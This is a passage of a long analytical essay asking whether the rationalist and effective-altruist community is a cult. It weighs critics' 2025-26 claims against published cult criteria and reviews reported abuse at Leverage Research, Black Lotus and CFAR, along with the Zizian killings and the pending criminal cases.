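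In the same column, Chivers admitted that Alexander had persuaded him that sexist discrimination couldn't be the whole reason so few women are in technology. He had already taken this line in the book's feminism chapter, so the LessWrong team member was right to hear Alexander's voice in the book, at least on that subject. Chivers closed the column by quoting a joke from *A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021) that if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things. By then, Chivers and Aaronson had each defended the other in print.

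A month later, someone on the forum asked Chivers what mistakes effective altruists make with journalists. He said he was reluctant to give advice after he "got it so badly wrong" over Alexander and the Times.

Chivers was being a bit hard on himself. Alexander, who had the most to lose, had believed the same thing. He reported that Metz had promised a mostly positive article, and thought it would probably have been a very nice one apart from the use of his surname (Alexander, 2020). The article may also have become more hostile during eight months of public argument, in which case Chivers could have been right about Metz's intentions in June.

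Still, his mistake is relevant to the verdict. A polite man who shared Chivers's interests told him about his plans, and Chivers believed him and vouched for him to people who could get hurt. Chivers's belief that people can leave the rationalist community freely depends on much the same kind of trust, because polite people who shared his interests told him that nothing was wrong. They may well have been telling the truth, but Chivers's impression that somebody means well is not a very reliable guide to what will happen to other people.

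Chivers vouched for Metz and came to regret it, but Alexander had been right when he vouched for Chivers by betting $1,000 on him. A nervous community that chooses reporters on its friends' advice will sometimes admit a hostile one, but will more often get sympathetic ones like Chivers.

On the forum, Chivers mentioned that some rationalists and effective altruists had approved when he admitted that one of his forecasts was wrong. The praise was harmless, but it does mean that he valued the good opinion of the people he had judged. Another reader asked which three things he would add if he rewrote the book. He could think only of a chapter he had cut and rather liked, about Occam's razor, the rule that you should prefer simpler explanations. The book had been out for almost two years, and if anyone had written to him in that time about a bad experience in the community, he didn't think of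 it as something to add. But he was answering dozens of questions in the week his next book came out, so it would be unfair to read too much into this.

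## The case that the community is a cult, tested against definitions

The rationalists' fiercest critics mostly ignored Chivers's book, so their case is in what they wrote about the community itself. They wrote a lot between August 2025 and October 2026, much of it about the community's money, influence and sex lives, and rather little about whether anyone there is trapped.

### The accusation in 2025 and 2026

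Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written a book about technology as a new religion, watched the rationalist and EA movements grow at the university over about a decade. Cade Metz quoted him in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). Epstein mentioned the billions of dollars at stake and the lives changing around the world because of one group's eccentric vision, and asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be" before it counts as a cult. He answered, "Not much." He also said that cultish and fundamentalist religions often get people to ignore present problems and concentrate on a fantastical future.

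Metz described the religious side of the community. The organisation that runs LessWrong has a gated campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven, which cost $16.5 million. People meet there every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, and Metz compared this to Bible study. Hundreds of people celebrate the winter solstice each year with songs, stories and questions about the fate of the world. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology, told Metz that religion is text, story and ritual, and that the rationalists have all three.

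This is a reasonable argument that the community resembles a religion, but Epstein's argument that it is a cult is weaker. A central bank also has billions at stake and changes lives around the world, and plenty of people have an eccentric vision without having a cult. His remark about a fantastical future assumes that the danger from AI isn't real, but if it is real, worrying about it now is common sense.

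A year later, many more people had a reason to ask who the rationalists were. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those who make AI sincerely think it might kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him.

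Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. But this one reached a far bigger audience, and some writers responded by looking into the backgrounds of the people who gave it.

Within a week, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had been an effective altruist before he worked on large AI models, and that his resignation was part of an organised attempt to manipulate the media. In 2021 Coxon had held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly taken effective-altruist money. In 2022 he apparently received a scholarship of $20,159 from a foundation that funds much of the movement, though Goertzel admitted the exact figure was "online gossip at this point".

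If Goertzel is right about all of this, Coxon was already worried about AI when he took the job. Michael Vassar defended MIRI with the same sort of fact, telling Barrat that its staff usually saw the danger before they had heard of MIRI. Goertzel treats it as a sign of a plot, but someone who fears AI might well want to work where people are building it, and might choose a good moment to resign, without taking orders from anybody. Coxon also left Anthropic, not the rationalists, so his resignation doesn't show how hard it is to leave them.

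On 16 September the software engineer Ian Duncan published a much longer essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He thinks we need to understand the people making the warning in order to judge it. He describes them as a social scene, "not a secret society", and says that friendships, grants and sexual relationships run through the same institutions that are asking the public to trust them about AI.

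The Chinese technology site Huxiu ran an abridged translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). The translator turned "the end of the decade" into the end of the century, so the translation is more reliable on Duncan's general argument than on his details. According to this version, the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules about conflicts of interest. It also describes polyamory as overlapping so heavily with power that it is hard to refuse without sacrificing one's whole social network.

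SE Gyges argues in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (October 2026) that the field's intellectual centre is a sex cult "started by a fan fiction author" and that everybody else in AI safety is, in effect, a smokescreen for it. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and who wrote in September that Yudkowsky's circle were "so deep in their sex cult and their high horse" that they had made themselves hard to take seriously. Roon then called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century.

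Roon isn't a neutral witness, because MIRI would like companies such as OpenAI to stop what they are doing. Gyges has better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Gyges complains that people hide this influence by calling themselves "rationalist adjacent", which is almost exactly what Chivers called himself. Some of them may well be hiding it. But introducing founders to an investor isn't evidence of running a sex cult, or of how anyone in Berkeley treats their partners.

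### Conflicts of interest and strange beliefs

In a small town, the planning officer might be married to the biggest builder, the mayor might have invested in the builder's company, and they might all go on holiday together. Residents should worry about these ties, and about any report in which the planning officer finds the builder's houses perfectly safe, but the ties don't make the town a cult.

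Duncan's complaint about AI safety is mostly of this kind, and so are his remedies. In Huxiu's summary, he wants people to declare their interests, independent researchers to repeat important results, and outsiders to supervise the field. These are sensible ideas, but they would be very odd remedies for a cult such as the Peoples Temple, most of whose members in Guyana died in a mass suicide and murder in 1978.

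His point about refusing is different because it concerns coercion. If someone turns down a partner and then loses their friends and their chance of a grant, the word "cult" starts to look fair. The overlap he describes makes this possible, and it has probably happened to someone. To know whether it happens often, or whether anyone arranges it on purpose, we would need to hear from those who refused.

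Strange beliefs are a poor guide to whether a group is a cult, and most people seem to know this. Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, has an online tool that calculates a group's "cult score" from fifteen questions. *What makes something a cult?*, by Travis M., used data from 1,528 people who had used the tool to test how strongly current and former members' answers to each question correlated with how much of a cult they thought their group was overall. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. Unusual predictions about the future had the weakest correlation, at 0.36, and unusual practices had the second weakest, at 0.41. The best single predictor was whether the group discouraged members from looking for information outside it. When the analysis included all fifteen answers together, pressure to conform was the strongest predictor, and unusual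 predictions no longer made a statistically significant difference.

The people who used the tool had chosen to spend time on a cult questionnaire, so they probably know more about cults than most people. Cause and effect are also unclear, since someone who has decided that their old church was a cult may remember it as more controlling. Still, the results are some evidence for a step in Chivers's argument that he mostly had to assume, that people object to cults because they are controlling and not because they are weird. The rationalists plainly have unusual predictions and practices, but these are the two worst predictors on the list.

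On his podcast, Clearer Thinking, Greenberg guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults, and that a group with three or four of them starts to seem "cult-y". People then don't distinguish clearly between a group with a few of the traits and a group with all of them. This may explain why the rationalists get called a cult. They have strong beliefs that most people don't share and a founder whom many of them admire, so they are close to three or four traits before anyone has asked how they treat each other.

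In the definition that LessWrong preserves, Scott Alexander suggested that some people say "cult" because they no longer have a word for anything between unconnected individuals and an actual cult. He has a point, since a Victorian who met a few hundred people with their own songs, schools and marriages would have compared them to a chapel congregation.

More recently, Alexander rated communities out of ten for how far they had built a life apart from everyone else. The Amish got 10, cults and communes 9.5, and serious Christians 6. The rationalists got 5, the same as gay and transgender people with their own bars, sports and neighbourhoods. He lives on a street with five other rationalist families and a tiny rationalist school, and the Bay Area community has its own dating sites, holidays and choir. The scale is useful, but it doesn't measure how a group treats its members, which can be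 good or bad at any score.

Alexander also exaggerates how much vocabulary we have lost. Some scholars of religion prefer "new religious movement", and "high-demand group" is a good term for a group that asks a lot of its members. Asterisk uses the second term to introduce its article on rationalist cults. If the rationalists are a high-demand group, or include such groups, saying they are "not a cult" is true but leaves out something a new member would want to know.

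### Two definitions and what they were for

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wasn't writing about Californians who share houses. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) is about the Chinese Communist programme for remaking people's beliefs, and he based it on interviews with Westerners and Chinese people who had been through it. Many of the Westerners had been in prison. He described eight features of an environment that tries to take over a person's mind:

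- **Milieu control.** The group controls what people read, hear and say, and in the end what they say to themselves.
- **Mystical manipulation.** Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to prove that the group has a higher purpose.
- **Demand for purity.** The world is divided into pure and impure, and members always feel guilty because they can't be pure enough.
- **Confession.** Members have to reveal their faults, and the group can use what they reveal.
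- **Sacred science.** The doctrine is beyond question, and also supposed to be scientifically correct.
- **Loaded language.** Stock phrases bring an argument to an end before it has started.
- **Doctrine over person.** If your own experience contradicts the doctrine, your experience must be wrong.
- **Dispensing of existence.** The group decides who deserves to exist, and outsiders may not.

Many people have since used these features to think about cults. The features describe well how someone can lose the ability to disagree, but Lifton set no threshold, and mild forms of some of them are easy to find anywhere. Rationalists often say "crux" and "update", but many professions have jargon too. Loaded language is a problem when it stops people thinking, and a visitor can't tell whether it does from a list of odd words.

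The sociologist Janja Lalich and the psychologist Michael Langone wrote *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* for people who needed help. It lists patterns for readers to compare with a group that they, a friend or a relative have been in, to see whether there is cause for concern. Lalich and Langone put attempts at influence and control at the core of cults, and point out that many members aren't fully aware of how much others have manipulated them.

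That is a problem for anyone who defends the rationalists by saying that the members seem happy, as Chivers more or less did. It would also be easy to abuse, because no group could disprove the charge if its members' contentment were dismissed on the grounds that they might be unaware.

*Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* warns against using its list to score a group. The copy on the website of the parliament of Victoria, Australia, says the list isn't a "cult scale" or a definitive checklist. ICSA Today (2015), the magazine of the International Cultic Studies Association, similarly said that no scientific test can settle beyond dispute whether a group is a cult. A real group can be compared with the typical cult, but the comparison shouldn't include only the observations that fit.

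The Group Psychological Abuse Scale gives researchers a numerical score, though Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) asked people to use it only for research. According to Psychiatric Times, it came out of a study of 308 former members of 101 groups. The scale therefore has the opposite weakness to Chivers's book, because the researchers heard only from people who had left. The same article suggests that clinicians are comfortable with the word "cult" because they are more likely to see the casualties. Clinicians who treat those casualties will know a lot about the harm, but may overestimate how common it is.

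### Five criteria

The two lists overlap a good deal, and five of their criteria matter most here. The rationalists do well on some and less well on others.

It is hard to argue that anyone controls what rationalists read. Most of them are online all day, and effective altruists once held a contest with cash prizes for the best criticism of their own movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lighthaven, refused to let The New York Times look around it. But turning away a reporter doesn't stop members from leaving, and the rationalists had already quarreled once with that paper.

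A milder problem is that people with access to the whole internet can still listen mostly to their friends. Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who wrote Asterisk's article, recommends having several friends who aren't rationalists and checking your beliefs with someone you didn't meet through the group. Brennan presumably gives this advice because some rationalists don't already follow it. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". This is a bad habit rather than milieu control, though it would make them easier to control if someone wanted to.

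Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for an unquestioned leader. People study his essays every week at Lighthaven, where a sign on a locked door reads "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". But an unquestioned leader also has to direct his followers, and according to Brennan, Yudkowsky rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan also says that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages members from isolating themselves. A rationalist who replied to Metz's article wrote that every other rationalist they had met had some complaint about Yudkowsky. The community as a whole does pretty well on this criterion, though a small group inside it could still have its own unquestioned leader.

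There is also good evidence that rationalists tolerate doubt, at least about ideas. People who decide the whole project is misguided sometimes call themselves post-rationalists, and they often stay friends with rationalists.

Doubt about a colleague or a technique may be more dangerous. Duncan mentions psychological workshops that former participants describe as coercive, and in Huxiu's version he accuses CFAR of mind control. In Brennan's much milder account, CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching, managing people and therapy, but it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. Both could be partly right. A volunteer who dislikes an exercise can go home after an hour, but an employee whose manager is also more or less their therapist has told their fears to the person who decides whether they keep their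 job. That is uncomfortably close to what Lifton meant by confession.

The community's defenders rely most on the criterion of how easily members can leave. In *A hypothesis for why some people mistake EA for a cult*, an effective altruist argues that if leaving a group would be terrible for you, the group can make staying worse too, with longer hours or stranger bosses, and you will put up with it. A cult deliberately makes leaving harder, for instance by moving people away from home or making them drop their old friends. The author thinks EA doesn't do this. Another effective altruist, in *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, says that people are free to come and go, since there is no oath, fee or initiation.

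They are surely right about most people who call themselves effective altruists and most readers of LessWrong, who have nothing to resign from. But how much someone would lose by leaving depends on what they have elsewhere. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who found the community at fourteen through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, told Metz that it attracts outsiders, such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion. She also said that a summer programme at Lighthaven matters more than academia for getting into AI safety. If that teenager later moved to Berkeley and got a job through the programme, they would lose nearly everything by leaving, even if nobody had planned it that way.

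Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from groups that went wrong, told Brennan that people can come out of the same group with very different experiences, and that one of the main differences is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. So two honest people can disagree about whether the same house was a cult. Whether anyone deliberately made it harder to leave also matters morally, though it may not feel very important to the person who can't leave.

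The rationalists are most vulnerable to the charge that they believe the ends justify the means. If you think that everyone might die and that your project could prevent it, almost any sacrifice can seem justified. One person told Brennan that "something, something dead babies" can justify a lot. In the Harry Potter story, as Huxiu summarises it, Harry believes in "heroic responsibility", the idea that any disaster you could have stopped is your fault, even if you followed all the rules. Hermione objects that this leaves little for other people to do, and Duncan thinks she never gets a satisfactory answer.

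Yudkowsky told Chivers that he doesn't think people should break rules whenever the sums seem to favour it. Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about things you shouldn't do even when you have a really good argument for doing them, "like murder". It is a little alarming that this needs saying, but Brennan did say it in a magazine that other rationalists read.

Gyges includes a 2023 passage from Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs. The proposal is frightening, but he made it in public and addressed it to governments, which run some risk of nuclear war over much smaller things. It is not the same kind of act as a leader telling his followers to lie to their families for the cause.

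### Scoring effective altruism

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum scored EA on a list very similar to Lalich and Langone's, despite the warning about totals. The list had fourteen items, each worth between 0 and 1, and EA's total was 3.9. Paul Crowley, who had helped Chivers with his book, thought two of the scores were wrong. He would have given at most 0.25 for "ends justify means", because he thought effective altruists were "pretty strong" on the principle that ends don't justify means. He would have given at least 0.25 for leaders who make members feel guilty to control them.

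| Item | Original score | With Crowley's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied with bringing in new members | 1 | 1 |
| Expects inordinate amounts of members' time | 1 | 1 |
| Preoccupied with making money | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Elitist, with a special status or mission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teaches that its ends justify unethical means | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Us-versus-them mentality | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaders use guilt to control members | 0 | 0.25 |
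| The other seven items | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 14** | **3.9** | **3.9** |

Crowley lowered one item by a quarter of a point and raised another by the same amount, so the total didn't change. (He said "at most" and "at least", so his total could be anywhere from 3.65 to 4.65.) But he had described a different movement. The original scorer's effective altruists were a bit too ready to excuse bad behaviour, and nobody was using guilt against them. Crowley's had better principles, but someone was using guilt to keep them in line. That difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to let a relative join, and the total doesn't show it.

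Recruitment, time and money account for 2.8 of EA's 3.9 points. A political party in an election year would get most of those points, and so would a rowing club that hoped to send someone to the Olympics. A group that got nothing for those three but a full point each for punishing doubt, dictating how members live, cutting them off from their families and controlling them through guilt would score 4, almost the same as EA, even though it would be much more dangerous.

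Users also disputed some of the scores. The scorer first gave EA 0.2 for elitism, then raised it to 0.5 after someone pointed out that many effective altruists fit the description of being on a special mission to save humanity worryingly well. Another user thought the item about an unquestioned leader deserved more than zero because some people had owned stickers that read "What would SBF do", after Sam Bankman-Fried. The scorer hadn't heard of the stickers and hoped their owners now felt really dumb. Someone else objected that by such high standards no community anywhere would score 0.

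This scoring covered EA, not the rationalists. The scorer knew that some people hero-worship Yudkowsky but was saving that for a separate rationalist count. The rationalists would presumably score higher than EA on the leader criterion and lower on recruitment and money, so their total could easily be similar.

Members also have a stake in the result when they score their own group. The rationalist who replied to Metz used the first list of cult warning signs that came up on Google, which had ten, and gave the community one point, for members who feel they are never good enough. A reader then answered the same questions as a loyal Mormon would, and the Mormon church did about as well. The reader wasn't trying to prove either group is a cult. The answers depend heavily on whom you ask, because nearly everyone thinks their own leaders are accountable and their own fears about outsiders are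 reasonable.

### How much of the argument is about the word

Epstein and Chivers are partly arguing about the word "cult". Without it, Epstein would have to say that a rich movement with an eccentric vision has too much influence over other people's lives. Chivers could agree with most of that and keep his verdict, since he was asking whether the members are free to refuse and to leave. Showing that the rationalists pass a cult checklist would therefore not persuade Epstein.

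Without the word "cult", Duncan's case would be almost as strong. Whatever they believe, people who assess AI companies shouldn't sleep with the staff or rely on the same donors without disclosing it. Gyges would need a new title, but could still argue that Yudkowsky's admirers shouldn't make policy.

The rest of the dispute is about facts, namely whether people near the centre of the community have lost homes, jobs or friends for saying no and, if so, whether others helped them or looked away. Another commenter on the reply to Metz grew up in a strict religion and usually tells people that rationalism is a secular religion that has spawned several cults. That is a factual claim, though it may sound like a compromise between Chivers and his critics, and we can check it against what happened in particular groups such as Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians.

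## Coercive groups around the community and what they show about the verdict

Most of what outsiders know about coercion among the rationalists became public after Chivers's hardback was published in June 2019. Former members published accounts in 2021, Bloomberg ran an investigation in 2023, and prosecutors in several states are pursuing members of a group called the Zizians. Some of this evidence is one person's memory, some is an organisation admitting a mistake, and hardly any of it has been tested at trial.

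### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a non-profit that aimed to make the world much better, mainly by working out how people's minds work. Its researchers lived together, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, next to Berkeley. They mixed with rationalists, though many rationalists disapproved of them. The original organisation fell apart in 2019.

Zoe Curzi, who had worked there, published an account of it on Medium on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum. The journalist Max Read (2025) quotes it in a newsletter about the Zizians. Curzi described group "debugging" sessions, lasting two to six hours, in which her faction tried to identify and remove a "demon" that had got into their minds from a rival faction. She said people there "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government".

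Ozy Brennan, who interviewed people from Leverage for Asterisk, explains how researchers there came to believe in demons. Leverage began with a theory of psychology called Connection Theory, which was supposed to show how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of people's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which you resolve to tell the truth and then say what you really believe. Someone briefly annoyed with their partner might report that they didn't love them, and break up. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices, and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. "Demon" was a metaphor for one of these processes. Over time many researchers took the metaphor more literally, and even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant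 working around other people's beliefs about magic.

Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one person. In the worst research groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, and the trainer who broke you down in a six-hour session couldn't sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. Leaving was hard because Leverage housed and fed its researchers, handled their post and looked after them when a session set off a breakdown. They mostly found their friends and partners there too, and some felt helpless when they left.

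That is close to a coercive group, though apparently nobody designed it that way. Sharing a house saved money, and looking after someone in a crisis is usually kind. Some of the research groups stayed fairly normal to the end. Leverage's former head of operations published a long defence of the organisation in December 2021.

The rationalists discussed Curzi's account in public. *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong thread about it, links to the transcript of a conversation between Leverage founder Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon of CFAR ten days after Curzi published.

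### MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to write on LessWrong about her time at and around MIRI and CFAR. As Read quotes her, she described "psychotic breaks involving demonic subprocess narratives" and said people in positions of power would "debug" their juniors. She and others had drifted away from old friends and relatives, who "didn't understand how high-impact the work we were doing was".

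This is one former employee's account, but it matters more to Chivers's verdict than Leverage does. Rationalists could say that Leverage was an odd group outside the community, but MIRI and CFAR are at its centre, and Chivers had relied on one of CFAR's founders as a source.

Scott Alexander replied in the comments that he blamed a circle around Michael Vassar more than MIRI or CFAR. Vassar was the former president of MIRI and had once assured James Barrat that its staff were the opposite of joiners. Alexander said that Vassar's circle thought ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" people from it with difficult conversations and often psychedelic drugs, and that this had contributed to several breakdowns. Taylor disputed this in a follow-up post. Alexander later interviewed many of the people involved and withdrew his main accusation, saying he had been wrong to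 think Vassar was making people psychotic.

Alexander's reply was an odd defence of the community even before he retracted part of it. The rationalists would hardly have been cleared if a former head of MIRI had been running a coercive circle among people from MIRI and CFAR. All that is left of the argument is that several people had severe breakdowns and that Taylor and Alexander disagreed about the cause. Read wrote, "It all kinda sounds pretty culty to me!" but decided he didn't have the patience to get to the bottom of it.

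### Black Lotus and the Bloomberg report

Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill, who volunteered and worked for CFAR. The camp's philosophy came partly from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Dill supposedly understood that philosophy best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. Brennan's article in Asterisk calls him an "alleged rapist" and mentions violated sexual boundaries and pressure to take drugs. One interviewee thought Dill did more harm by teaching that everyone is secretly selfish, and took a long time to trust people again.

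Dill had a clever way of dealing with objections. When a follower complained about him, Dill asked a few others for their opinion. If three told him he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the person who had complained.

In 2018 two people accused Dill of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. They had both been 19, and he was about twice their age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochism that went far beyond what they were comfortable with. In response, a CFAR committee circulated the summary of an investigation that had largely cleared him of earlier claims. The committee wrote that he "should be seen as an ally" and praised his "sense of heroic responsibility", the virtue that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter believes in. After an outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded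 the committee and banned Dill from its events.

The accusations against Dill are unproven, and he didn't respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. In its apology, CFAR admitted only to mishandling them. The episode is a problem for the argument that any large group contains a few bad people. CFAR, a central organisation, received complaints about Dill and vouched for him, partly because he seemed useful to the cause.

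Most people outside the community could first learn about Dill in 2023, when Bloomberg published an investigation by Ellen Huet, some of which Read reproduces. Five women, some anonymous because they feared retribution, said men in the community had sexually assaulted them or behaved improperly towards them. Women who went to the police or the community's mediators said others branded them as trouble and ostracised them while protecting the men. The social scene overlapped with the AI industry, so there were professional repercussions too.

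Chivers thought that people could refuse and leave without punishment, but these women say they were punished for speaking up. They were also describing the ordinary social scene, not one of the coercive groups. Five accounts aren't enough to show how often this happened in a community of thousands, and a news organisation doesn't test evidence as a court would. But Chivers's claim was general, so a few well-founded exceptions are enough to make it unsafe to rely on.

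### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety, and went to workshops and talks around MIRI and CFAR. According to Read's summary of the philosophy she developed on her blog, she thinks any creature that might be sentient should have human rights, so eating meat is part of a holocaust. She also thinks the two halves of the brain are separate people, each of whom may or may not be good. Someone senior at CFAR told her she would probably be "net negative" for AI safety. She later came to believe an accusation of sexual abuse at MIRI, made on a website that no longer exists. Read repeats the accusation without endorsing it.

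In November 2019, five months after Chivers's book came out, LaSota and three others in Guy Fawkes masks blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Police arrested all four. Somebody then set up a website to warn rationalists about LaSota. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, repeats Salamon's explanation to The New York Times. Salamon thought LaSota and her friends had come hoping to be main characters in the story, found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway.

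News reports link the group to six deaths. In November 2022 members were living in vehicles on land in Vallejo, California, and their elderly landlord, Curtis Lind, was trying to evict them. Someone ran a sword through his chest, and he shot and killed one of the members, Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, in their Pennsylvania home. Lind survived the sword attack and was due to testify about it, but someone stabbed him to death in January 2025. Three days later, border agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

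Two of the six were therefore Zizians. Lind shot one of them, and another border agent shot the other. That leaves four people whom members of the group may have murdered. (California has also charged two members with Borhanian's murder, presumably because prosecutors blame them for starting the fight.)

WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges in 3 states* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial in February 2026. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one member got bail in Maryland later that month. The table gives each defendant's latest reported status.

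| Defendant | Main accusations | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind; Borhanian's murder | Repeated postponements; Dao's case on hold over mental competency; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty (February 2026) |
| Maximilian Snyder | Lind's murder | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Teresa Youngblut | Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; no trial date (June 2026) |
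| Michelle Zajko | Her parents' murder; lying to a gun dealer; gun and drug offences in Maryland | Murder charges filed in June 2026; had earlier denied killing them |
| Ziz LaSota | Gun and drug offences in Maryland; obstructing the Zajko investigation | Will represent herself in the federal gun case (November 2026) |
| Daniel Blank | Gun and drug offences in Maryland | Awaiting trial; his lawyer has tried to distance him from the others (February 2026) |

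The newest murder charges are against Michelle Zajko, over the deaths of her parents. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) reports that a neighbour's camera recorded a car arriving at their house late on the night they died and, two minutes later, a voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". The prosecutor is certain she was there and arranged the deaths, but doesn't think she acted alone. "We don't have a smoking gun," he said. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had earlier quoted a letter Zajko wrote from jail, in which she denied murdering her parents and said, "My friends and I aren't a murder cult".

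In Vermont, the U.S. Department of Justice has given formal notice that it will seek the death penalty for Youngblut. Courthouse News reports that the judge in California may try Leatham separately because of doubts about Dao's competency.

The authorities call LaSota the group's leader, but in March 2026 she faced no charge of causing any of the deaths, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Her lawyers said she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. The latest development concerns a gun charge, as Fenton (2026) reported in November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Her control over the others is also still an allegation, though a trial might eventually show how much she had.

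### Brennan's ten interviews

Brennan's August 2025 study for Asterisk is a serious attempt to explain what these groups have in common. Brennan talked to ten people associated with groups including Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and to people who remembered the community's early days. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of them personally, so people wary of journalists were willing to talk.

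The most revealing question was a dull one about daily life in the group. People from the bad groups described talking all day about psychology and each other. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant you intended to let down your comrades. People from groups that turned out well said they had learned to drive, got their first programming job, or once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

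Brennan thinks part of the trouble comes from what the Sequences seem to promise. Some readers come hoping that an authority will fix their thinking and give them a part in saving humanity. They find ordinary people with no special tricks, and some go looking for a leader who will keep the promise. Many of those who end up in bad groups are mentally ill, broke or traumatised. Transgender people are especially likely to join one, because their families often cut them off and they can struggle to find friends who accept them.

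But vulnerable people don't always come to harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, so he did both. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Life at Benton House was demanding, but it left him more able to live without the group, while Leverage left some of its researchers less able to do so.

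Isolation makes things worse, because people check whether an idea is mad by asking those around them. Dill isolated people on purpose when he chose which follower to send. At Leverage the isolation came from shared housing, secrecy between research groups and a reluctance to sack anyone. The wider community added to it, because Leverage researchers had to justify their employer at rationalist parties. They went to fewer parties as a result, and lost touch with people who might have told them that demons aren't real.

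Brennan's most surprising claim is that beliefs can be the main cause of abuse in a group. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted this was true of theirs, whereas many academics who study abusive groups treat the doctrine as a sort of excuse and blame threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means noticing what follows from a belief and acting on it. They also admire "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to do something odd or break the rules. A philosopher with a mistaken theory about how to respond to threats might only publish a bad paper, but Brennan thinks the Zizians believed you should always escalate and applied that theory to their landlord and the police.

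Believing that a lot is at stake can have a similar effect. Dill persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, curing him would be worth almost any amount of their time and money.

The Zizians are Brennan's shakiest example because the group has no former members to interview, which Brennan admits makes any account of its workings speculative. Read found the idea that Zizians must never surrender on the website that warns people about LaSota, but couldn't find it in LaSota's own writing. Before he allegedly killed Lind, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, nobody was coercing him, and he was so loosely involved that leaving the group wouldn't have been hard.

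Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and thinks the rest of the community works well. People there gossip and quarrel, but they mostly look after each other and hold barbecues with vegan options. This is a member's opinion, though Brennan also says the community fails a lot of people. The division between a healthy community and a few unhealthy groups fits the cases of Leverage and Black Lotus quite well, but it fits those of CFAR's committee and the women who talked to Bloomberg much less well.

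### Whether the community breeds such groups

Read thinks the groups are a natural product of the community. He wrote his newsletter within a couple of weeks of the Vermont shootout, mostly from what rationalists had posted online. He gets Lind's first name wrong, but his main argument doesn't depend on the details of the case.

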